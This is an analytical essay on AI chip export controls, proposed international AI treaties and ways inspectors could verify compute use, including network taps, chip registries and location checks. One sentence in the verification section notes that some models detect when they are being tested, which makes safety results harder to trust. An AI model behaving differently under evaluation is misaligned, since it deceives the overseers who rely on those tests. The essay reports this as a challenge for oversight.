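The main argument for control by one country is speed. BIS released the November rule on a Monday, and it took effect that Thursday. The Wassenaar Arrangement normally changes its lists once a year, and only by consensus. BIS also did not wait for Congress to enact the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give the bureau clear authority over remote access.

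That haste has made the rule legally weaker. Fedasiuk recalls that BIS considered controlling computing services in the mid-2000s, but its legal office decided it lacked the authority. WilmerHale doubts that BIS now has the authority to impose every part of the rule, and cannot identify which prohibition the licences for existing data centres would lift. BIS's announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions* reports drafting errors and a large loophole that still lets Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres in the United States.

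BIS has also tried to apply its new reading retroactively, maintaining that the 2023 rule always covered data centres where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half the computing power. It invites companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Yet the bureau had earlier advised that computing services were outside its regulations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), in May 2025 it treated training AI models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, but did not ban the service. A company that relied on this advice may now hesitate to disclose anything, since disclosure could expose it to penalties.

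Critics also consider the rules less legitimate than ones governments agree on together. The five countries had no vote, and the rule favours American companies over theirs. Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, needs a licence to receive chips for a service used mainly by the country's public sector and research agencies, while an American-owned competitor does not. In The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*, Ramkishen Rajan, a Singapore-based economist, points out that two companies in the same building could face different rules because of where their headquarters are.

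The difference has a security rationale, since BIS can more easily punish a company based in the United States. But it also looks like industrial policy, which makes it harder to ask other governments for sensitive information. Buyers have never had much say in the supplier groups' rules either, though those rules at least needed support from several exporting countries. Some proposals would put chip controls in a treaty, partly to answer this complaint.

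The risk that Washington will reverse its rules may do more to discourage disclosure. It abandoned the Diffusion Rule within four months of publishing it. In November 2025 it suspended for one year a rule extending export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) links this to trade talks in which China suspended its own restrictions on rare earths. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made possible some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, subject to review, a volume limit and checks on customers. Ten months later the bureau made it harder for Chinese companies to rent the same chips in Malaysia.

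Each change may have had a good reason, and being able to change rules quickly also lets a government correct its mistakes. But Malaysia would need a law, trained officials and companies' cooperation to collect reliable figures from its data centres. It has less reason to make that effort if the next trade deal could remove the restrictions or the next scandal could add new ones even when it cooperates. The easier licensing for CoCom's cooperating countries had a basis in American law, which probably made it more dependable.

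### Chinese chips as an alternative

The controls could also undermine themselves by encouraging China to make its own chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or another domestic maker, and those sales pay for better designs and factories. China had been trying to become self-sufficient in chips since well before 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to support that effort.

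Available estimates suggest that Huawei's AI chip output was growing from a low level. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year and that he expected most or all of them to go to companies in China. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 units of its leading AI chip in 2026. Neither figure establishes how many usable chips the factories delivered, because the first comes from the official responsible for the controls and the second is a company's plan. Huawei's chips are also individually weaker than Nvidia's best.

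Chinese companies' demand for rented American chips is more recent evidence that Chinese chips were not yet an adequate substitute. Moonshot would have had less reason to train its model in Thailand if it could have obtained enough equally good chips in China. But companies also rent chips abroad to be closer to foreign customers, so this demand does not measure the shortage in China.

The United States and its allies are trying to slow the alternative supply while increasing demand for it. Dutch and Japanese controls keep some of the best chipmaking machines out of China. The November rule makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made in Taiwan or South Korea. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's AI chips risked violating American export law, which could deter foreign buyers. India took 22 years to replace the rocket engine it could not buy. China has a far larger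 industry and more money than India had, but advanced chips are harder to make in quantity than rocket engines.

How far countries such as Malaysia can resist American conditions depends on whether China has chips to export. If Huawei could supply its home market and also sell large numbers of chips abroad, a Malaysian data centre could refuse to name its customers and still expand. As long as most of Huawei's chips stay in China, few data-centre operators elsewhere have that choice, so Washington can still demand information they would rather not disclose.

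## Proposed AI agreements: who may join, what they disclose, what outsiders lose

The United States can at any time change the terms on which it sells AI chips, and the countries that buy them have no vote. Since 2023, researchers have drafted agreements that would replace or supplement this arrangement with common rules, but none is in force. Some would supply chips to any country that regulates its AI companies properly. Another would bring allied governments into a joint AI project with an American majority. The strictest would put the United States and China in charge of a worldwide ban on the most advanced systems.

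Most drafts deal with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. Developers train these systems on thousands of chips, so several drafts set limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps the chips carry out in training.

### Chips for countries that regulate

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, is an early proposal of this kind. An international organisation would certify countries, not companies. A country would qualify by holding its own AI developers to an agreed standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Precedents include the Financial Action Task Force and civil aviation, where an international body audits national regulators. If the United States finds that a country's aviation regulator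 falls short of the international standard, it stops that country's airlines from adding new American routes.

The import ban would face the problem that defeated the Montreal Protocol's plan for goods made with CFCs, which is that inspecting a product often doesn't show how it was made. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used AI to design a pump. As AI spreads, nearly every product will involve its use, so the ban would become either a general embargo or a rule that exporters could easily evade. Chips are easier to control because few companies make them, and two later proposals rely mainly on controlling chips.

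*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) starts from the leverage that the United States and its allies have because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and stopping outsiders from undercutting either the regulation or the sharing. Membership would be "open to most states" willing to make all three commitments.

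Under this plan, governments would monitor the largest users of cloud computing on their territory. International inspectors could check members' compliance, as the IAEA's do, and members could assess one another, as in the Financial Action Task Force. Outsiders could lose access to chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who has them copy and run it). A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the same losses.

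O'Keefe suggests that the group could at first resemble CoCom, with procedures to check "the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". This would partly answer the complaint that the United States sets the rules alone, although a country like Malaysia would still have to join before it had a say. He acknowledges that his plan works best if private companies do most of the development, since governments may be much less willing to restrain AI projects that they run or fund themselves. The equivalent problem has never been solved under the NPT, because the five nuclear-weapon states choose which of their own facilities to open to inspection.

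Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a new International AI Agency that would set safeguards and monitor whether countries met them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, parties would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. Belfield takes this condition of supply from Article III of the NPT. A country that failed its assessment could fix the problems and ask for another.

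Members would disclose where their advanced chips are. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and inspectors would audit a random selection of sellers and data centres. Belfield thinks the registry could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. About one in 400,000 chips would be controlled, so outsiders could still buy nearly all the others.

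There are good reasons to expect denial to work, at least for a while. The agreement would need the active support of only five suppliers: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. According to Belfield, each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country cannot stay competitive by stockpiling them. This case assumes that the best AI will keep needing more computing power, and Belfield accepts that it would be much weaker if better algorithms removed that need.

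He expects critics to call the arrangement unfair, as they do the NPT, and mentions Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as large buyers that might resent it. The comparison is a little harsh, because any country could in principle qualify for chips, whereas the NPT allows no sixth nuclear-weapon state. But the threat of exclusion would discipline chip buyers much more than the countries that control the supply. Malaysia could lose its supply by failing an assessment. If the United States failed one, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cut off the country they rely on for their defence, which they would be very unlikely to do.

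Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely begin without China. He responds to the charge that this is antagonistic by arguing that the 2024 export controls simply cut China off, while his agreement would offer it a way back. That offer became less attractive when Washington began allowing some chip sales to China without such an assessment. Beijing has little reason to admit inspectors from an agency of American allies in return for access it can partly get by bargaining with Washington.

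### A joint project with an American majority

Governments could develop the most advanced AI together instead of certifying other countries' regulators. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sketches such a project, and warns that the details of the proposal are almost certainly wrong. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The proposed project is based on Intelsat, the consortium through which the United States and other countries built the first global satellite network, starting in 1964.

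The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Very large companies and other countries, including China, could buy shares and join later. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China away. The founders could turn down an applicant even if it was willing to pay and follow the rules.

Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project unless the project gave permission and supervised the work. The draft is otherwise vague about disclosure and does not specify what members would report about their chips or data centres.

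| Shareholder | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |

Voting power would depend on shares, but companies would have no vote. The United States could therefore make most decisions alone, and the others could never outvote it. For major decisions, such as releasing a model, the main proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty in the appendix requires only the two-thirds vote.

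This difference could determine whether the other founders have any real influence. If nobody else has bought shares yet and only the founders' votes count, the United States would have 52 of the 67 percentage points, or 78 per cent. It could then make every major decision alone under the appendix, but would need five other founders to agree under the main proposal.

One of Forethought's main hesitations about the project is that it could concentrate power, so the proposal adds physical checks. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down any data centre. If the technology allows, each founder would also hold one part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could run the model unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These checks may matter more than the votes, but a switch is useful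 only if the country hosting the data centre cannot disconnect it.

Intelsat also began with an American majority. Comsat, the American participant, held 61 per cent at first, but the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped each member at 40 per cent of the votes. Forethought's treaty would be temporary too, giving way to a permanent one within five years of the creation of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first. By then an American government might have far more to lose by giving up its majority than it had with satellites, so the precedent is not very reassuring.

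It is also unclear why Washington would share control. Forethought argues that allies could help pay, contribute researchers and secure the supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or to sell them to China. Forethought concedes that such threats look unlikely today, and expects them to become plausible only if governments believe that AGI is close. The American majority makes Washington more likely to accept the plan, but it gives the allies less reason to risk a confrontation to get it.

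### A ban led by the United States and China

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want governments to halt progress, possibly for decades, towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would let people go on using today's AI.

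| Computing used in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The draft sets no entry test, since it is meant for every country to join, but it requires far more disclosure than the proposals above. Within 120 days, each party would have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and put it in a declared and monitored facility. The American licence rule of November 2026 applies only above about 758 H100s. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a cluster of that size, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to reach the prohibited level of training.

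That calculation holds only while algorithms stay the same. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling to a third of its previous level each year, so after three years 16 chips could do what 432 can do now. The draft therefore also bans research that would make AI more capable or more efficient, and inspectors could interview researchers to check compliance. The ban is probably the draft's most controversial duty. The IAEA asks states to declare some research, but it does not stop scientists from improving reactors.

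An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, each holding a veto. The technical staff would pass everything they learned to both governments and, in the draft's words, would "not filter or withhold" any of it. Both governments would therefore receive whatever the staff learned about an Indian or Japanese data centre, while India and Japan would have no equivalent right to information about American or Chinese ones. Governments that worry about either power would find this hard to accept.

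The veto may also weaken inspections. Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but shorten the deadline for access to 24 hours. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft instead requires the council's approval, and council decisions require consensus, so China or the United States could apparently block an inspection of itself. Both countries would still have their own intelligence services and the staff's regular reports.

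*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spreads power more widely. Its council has 15 members with one vote each, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Eight votes would be enough to approve an inspection if all 15 took part. Parties would have to submit the code for medium-sized training runs before the runs begin and update their register of chips every 90 days. Smaller countries would have more reason to join this version, but the United States and China would have less, since the other members could outvote them on access to their most sensitive sites.

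### Force against outsiders

The draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict outsiders the most. Only parties could own or operate chips that might contribute to superintelligence, and under Article VI any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-party "has a presumption of denial". Even ordinary advanced chips, including the processors in modern phones, would need authorisation. Outsiders could still rent monitored computing power from parties, although Scher and colleagues note that the parties could end this too. They cite CoCom, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the American chip controls as precedents, but none of these excluded outsiders from so much ordinary trade.

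If sanctions and diplomacy failed, Article XII would allow parties to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities to prevent the creation of superintelligence, whether or not the state concerned had joined. One precedent is the bombing of Iran's nuclear plants in June 2025, after which the IAEA could no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium. An attack on a data centre could similarly leave inspectors unable to account for chips, because the attacked government would have a strong reason to hide those it had left. The threat is also much more credible against a small country than against China or the United States, which both have nuclear weapons.

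Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept such an agreement, but they expect that to change if leaders come to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. In that case, the two powers would join without a trade threat, and exclusion would mainly be a way to bring in third countries. The Cold War offers some support for this, if Coe and Vaynman are right that Washington and Moscow stopped their allies from getting nuclear weapons because both wanted to. But those governments kept their own nuclear weapons, while this agreement would require the two powers to give up the superintelligence they are racing to build.

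Others fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is more dangerous because it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They may be right, but their argument supports having some agreement, not every power this one would grant. They suggest narrow legal authority and multilateral control as safeguards, though a council of two governments would provide little multilateral control.

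### Slower development with open research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes a slower race instead of a ban in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* compares the plan to an arms control deal under which AI safety research continues.

The plan centres on disclosure. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that it seeks declarations and monitoring equipment for about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, the remaining 1 per cent would still equal 200,000 chips. At half their peak speed, these could carry out a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues, in about six days.

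The plan would also open AI research to outside scrutiny. One commenter on the announcement, who understood the plan to make ideas "totally transparent to the public", objected that researchers might then publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Someone pointed out in reply that the plan is also meant to slow progress in algorithms. Because outsiders could read the published research too, members would have little left to withhold from them except chips and computing power.

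The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the plan's openness but argues that it contains only half a deal, because the plan explains in detail how governments would see what everyone's chips were doing but not how they would decide what to do next. Friedman makes the related point that monitoring can establish that a state has broken a rule but gives the state no reason to keep accepting the rule when its leaders, the technology or the balance of power change. He is right that monitoring cannot supply the original motive, but it can help preserve one, as it did under START I by letting each side see that the other was complying.

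### What joining adds

The proposals offer joiners quite different things, and they also differ in how they treat a state that follows the rules without joining.

| Proposal | What a member receives | A state that complies without joining |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (O'Keefe) | Chips, and a choice of benefits such as cheap AI services, training or cash | No separate status |
| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Advanced chips, if the agency finds it compliant | No large purchases without the agency's approval |
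| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Frontier chips, votes and profits in line with its investment | AI services, trade in AI products, a small share of profits and a promise to respect its sovereignty |
| Ban on superintelligence (Scher and colleagues) | Chips in monitored facilities, with council members paying the running costs | No chips, though Taiwan could have a special arrangement |

Forethought's proposal defines the status of adherents in the most detail. A country is "in good standing" if it has not attacked members, for example by hacking them, and others can verify that it has not trained a model above the limit without permission. Countries in good standing would share 10 per cent of the project's profits, half divided equally and half by population. Suppose 160 countries with 6 billion people qualified and the project made $100 billion a year in profit. A country of 60 million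 would receive about $81 million a year, or $1.35 per person. To pay that country $100 per person, the project would have to make about $7.4 trillion a year.

Unless profits reached that scale, the money would be a minor incentive. Access to AI services and trade would matter more, and a country could have both without buying shares. It would join mainly for the chips, because only members could buy H100s or better. A country with no plans to build large data centres might reasonably stay outside. That would do little harm to the agreement, provided outsiders really had to prove they were keeping to the limit.

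Scher and colleagues leave much less room for this. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but Beijing would object to its joining as a state. They therefore suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan through an agreement that also involves the United States. They offer no other outsider a similar arrangement. The Montreal Protocol was more flexible, since any non-party could keep its trade by following the controls and reporting its data. A clause like that would suit a government willing to open its data centres but unable to get a treaty through its parliament.

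O'Keefe warns that a country might collect chips and model weights as benefits of membership and then leave with them. AI services delivered over the internet are a safer reward than weights because members can cut them off the same day, but cannot recall a copied model. A recipient may, however, see such services as another form of dependence.

### Leaving with the chips

The NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal and the Chemical Weapons Convention 90 days. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, during which the departing state would have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. They say they know of no real precedent for this.

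Surrendering chips matters more than the length of the notice, because a year's warning would only postpone the danger if a state kept its chips. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for their 16-chip cluster, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the prohibited level of 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours and reach 10²⁷, the limit in Forethought's draft, in about 117 days.

A government planning to break the agreement might not give notice at all, or might stop cooperating halfway through. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which sanctions did not deter, and suggest stronger measures that governments could add:

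- switches that would let the United States and China each disable the other's chips;
- chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences;
- data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew.

Each of these would make leaving harder but also make joining riskier. A state would have to trust that its partners would never use a switch to win an unrelated dispute. The surrender rule suits the two leading powers particularly badly, because if the United States withdrew, it would have to give up its chips under the supervision of a council made up of itself and China. Neither government is likely to sign that, so the exit terms would probably bind only the other members.

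Forethought's draft has no exit clause, which is a serious gap when half the data centres and more than half the shares would belong to one country. Belfield relies on a slower penalty, under which a state that stopped complying would keep its old chips but could not buy new ones, and would gradually fall behind. This penalty is easier to accept and probably enough against a country that wants to compete commercially, but it would not stop one that could do serious damage with the chips it already had.

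### Countries with other options

China is the clearest case of a country that may not need what an agreement offers. O'Keefe writes that his plan "would be seriously weakened" if China built its own chip industry and did not join. China could then supply chips to other outsiders, as it has supplied reactors to Pakistan. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by making China a founder, but Washington would find such an agreement much harder to accept than a club of allies.

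Allies have alternatives too. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could pool their computing power and probably produce competitive frontier models within a few years, although keeping up afterwards would take much more investment. Forethought lists such a programme, an "Airbus for AGI", among the threats allies could use in negotiations with Washington. It would probably still run on American-designed chips, so the United States could obstruct it, but the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could obstruct American projects in return. A mid-sized economy acting alone has much less to bargain with.

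Many countries also have a cheaper option, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A government or company can run these open models on its own computers without a supplier's permission. Two of them, the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The limit that Scher and colleagues propose would bar anyone from training another model on that scale. Members of Forethought's project would decide together whether to release any weights. If they did not, countries in good standing would use the project's models through a restricted online service.

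An agreement that rewards members with access to better AI has to limit open models, since otherwise outsiders could download what it is meant to deny them. Countries without large developers of their own would lose the most, such as those that adapt open models to local languages. Subsidised services could replace much of the practical benefit of open models, but not the independence they provide. People could keep using copies they have already downloaded, so outsiders would still have today's open models.

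### Where American and Chinese talks stand

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. Experts had already done some of the preparatory work. Tsinghua University's CISS, a Chinese centre for security studies, says it has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019. They also produced three reports on terminology, which matters because two governments cannot declare their "frontier models" to each other until they agree on what the term means.

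The two governments also agreed in 2024 to limit AI's control over nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues would build on that understanding in the first of six stages, when the two leaders would promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. In the second, the governments would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the hardware they use and the location and capacity of data centres. They would also warn each other before the largest training runs.

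A dialogue obliges neither side to do any of this. The second-stage reports would create the first real disclosure duty between the two countries. They would not require either country to admit inspectors or stop developing AI, and they could begin without a trade ban or a new organisation. But each government would be telling its main rival where its most valuable data centres are, and both may hesitate to do that after the attacks on Iran's declared nuclear sites.

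## What states could declare about AI and what inspectors could check

If the United States and China told each other about their largest data centres, each would want to check the other's report. Inspectors could count the chips with existing methods. Confirming what the chips computed is harder, and most of the equipment for that is still being planned. Banned research would be the hardest to detect, because much of it needs very few chips.

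### What a declaration could contain

| Subject | Evidence that could confirm it | What a state could hide | What disclosure could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made and sold | Factory output, company accounts, customs records | Secret production, smuggled chips | Customers and prices |
| Where the chips are | Serial numbers, site visits, location checks | Undeclared sites | Targets for sabotage or attack |
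| Data-centre power and capacity | Electricity meters, satellite images | Small sites, and what the power is for | Spare capacity and expansion plans |
| Large training runs | Computing records, repeats of sampled work | Runs split into parts or spread over several sites | Model designs and training methods |
| Safety test results | Repeat tests by outside experts | Untested models, and abilities the tests miss | Weaknesses that others could exploit |

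Chip production and sales are the easiest to check because few companies are involved. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a UN brief by scientific advisers, says one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This concentration supports Belfield's suggestion that a chip registry could start with reports from only six companies.

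Disclosure would burden states unevenly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Under equal rules, American companies would have far more hardware to declare. China would have fewer sites to reveal, but it would lose a larger share of its capacity if an attack destroyed any one of them.

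Training runs are harder to check. The EU's AI law puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but relies on them to report the figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to confirm such reports.

Safety test results would be the weakest part of a declaration. A test can show that a model can help someone make a weapon, but a failed attempt doesn't prove it can't, because a better-designed test might have succeeded. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, lists this unequal burden of proof among the main challenges, along with the conflict between transparency and security. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

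### How chips differ from nuclear material

Inspectors can count chips more exactly than they can measure plutonium because each chip is a separate object with its own serial number.

Unlike nuclear material, AI chips leave no radioactive trace. A swab can reveal undeclared nuclear work, as in Iran, but swabbing a warehouse floor would not show that AI chips had been there. A working data centre uses electricity and gives off heat, but chips in storage do neither. People can also use chips located in another country over the internet, which they can't do with uranium.

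The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium stays the same from year to year. An equivalent for AI would have to measure computing power rather than count chips, since one Nvidia B300 chip counts as about 3.4 H100s under the American licence rule. Analysts therefore express a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents".

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. If a state hides 1.5 per cent of that stock and the total triples over the next year, its hidden chips will make up only 0.5 per cent and be less useful for catching up with the leading developers. But better algorithms would let the same chips do more each year, so governments trying to keep everyone below a fixed level of AI ability would have to worry about them more.

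### From sales records to satellite images

| Method | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sales, customs and billing records | Companies, researchers and American officials use them |
| Site inspection | Feasible now, but no international AI agreement provides for it |
| Electricity and satellite data | Researchers use them for rough estimates |
| Remote chip location checks | Proposed for international agreements |
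| Confirming computations from sampled records | Engineers are planning small demonstrations |
| Tamper-resistant counters built into chips | Needs years of research and development |

Even outsiders can learn a lot from sales records. Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, and Epoch AI compares such figures with estimates based on the company's revenue. Most of the estimates in its *AI Chip Sales* could still be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Inspectors with access to the companies' own records could make much more accurate estimates.

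Customs records can expose diverted chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the gap is consistent with smugglers moving more than $3 billion worth of chips along this route. To close such gaps, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a registry much like Belfield's that would track each chip from owner to owner.

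Inspectors would have to visit declared sites to check that a registry's entries are accurate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) argues that these visits could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips and set up cameras to make sure none left the building. Managed access, as used at chemical plants, could protect some commercial secrets, but not the location of a site that inspectors have to visit. These visits also would not help inspectors find undeclared sites.

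Satellite images can help find large undeclared sites and check claims about known ones. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements and building permits did not always match what was happening at the sites, including in Memphis, Tennessee. Outsiders can sometimes estimate a site's computing power. Epoch AI puts Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2.

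Electricity use gives a rough idea of how many chips are running, but a weather simulation can use as much power as an AI training run. Software that also measures network traffic and how heavily the chips are used has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, according to Ansari. Those tests used cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work. Nor has anyone published how often power readings alone raise false alarms.

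Remote location checks would let inspectors check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 4 milliseconds of the request means that the chip is no more than 400 km away. A chip moved from Malaysia to Beijing could not reply to a server in Singapore that quickly. The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so a distant chip can't appear close unless someone copies its secret key. Many older chips may lack a suitable key, and the method doesn't work on a chip that is switched off.

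### Confirming a computation without seeing the model

Suppose an operator declares that its chips spent a week answering customers' questions with an approved model. Inspectors want to check that the chips were not training a new model, but the operator doesn't want to give them its model or the customers' questions.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes fitting network taps to every data cable between an AI cluster and the outside world. The taps calculate a "hash" of everything that passes through, a short code that would be different if anyone changed the data. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the data stays with the operator.

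Later, the inspectors choose some records at random. The operator loads the matching data into a sealed set of computers, which repeats the work and reports only whether the results agree. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the inspectors must be able to trust these computers to give the right answer, and the operator must be able to trust them to reveal nothing else. If 1 per cent of the records were false, 300 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

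An operator could still give accurate records of its declared work and use the chips' remaining time for undeclared work. The design in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from MIRI, therefore includes accounting for the chips' capacity and wiping their memory. If the declared work used only 60 per cent of that capacity, for example, the operator would have to account for the rest.

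Some chips can already prove they are genuine and confirm which program they are running, as *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains. But inspectors can rely on this only if they trust the chip's maker. The Chinese and US governments would each have reason to doubt reports from chips made by the other country's companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei. Network taps avoid this problem because they are separate from the chips and both sides can examine them.

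Cost should not be a serious obstacle to installing network taps at the boundary of a data centre. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates it at less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion facility. Traffic between the chips inside is much heavier, so Cankaya expects that taps there will have to be introduced gradually. The taps also have to catch nearly all communication, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) points out, and a hidden transmitter could defeat them.

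None of this is ready for a treaty. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, reports that researchers were still deciding how to build small demonstrations. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post about the AI Futures Project's proposal, says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. That may be optimistic for training runs. In a discussion of the MIRI design, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, one participant recommends starting with checks on the use of finished models and relying on later audits until methods for checking training are ready.

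Counters built into chips would take longer still. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips had them, or five and a half to eight years in total. He concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. He also argues that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as it does with the IAEA's seals.

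AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* replies that governments can start with simpler methods. Inspectors could work alongside a company's staff, question them, examine equipment and read digital records, much as inspectors do at banks and nuclear power stations. This is a good answer for a large training run at a known data centre, because many people would have to help conceal the run. But inspectors would see many more of a company's secrets than with hashes and sealed computers, so rival governments may be less willing to let them in.

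### What the missing chips could do

*Introducing Plan A* relays an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, mostly because they are in huge data centres or appear in the makers' customer records. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, the other 1.5 per cent comes to 300,000. If these chips run at 40 per cent of the H100's 16-bit speed, which is roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁷ operations, the limit in Forethought's draft, takes

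10²⁷ ÷ (300,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 8.3 million seconds,

or about 96 days.

The figure of 20 million is out of date. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the stock had passed 15 million. An April correction by Epoch AI, which describes 1 million as around 5 per cent of the total, implies about 20 million at the end of 2025. Figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip suppliers, put sales in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chip makers would have added about 22 million in the first nine months of 2026 and about 8 million more by early December, bringing the stock to roughly 50 million.

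| World stock | Hidden 1.5% | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 300,000 | 96 days |
| 50 million | 750,000 | 39 days |

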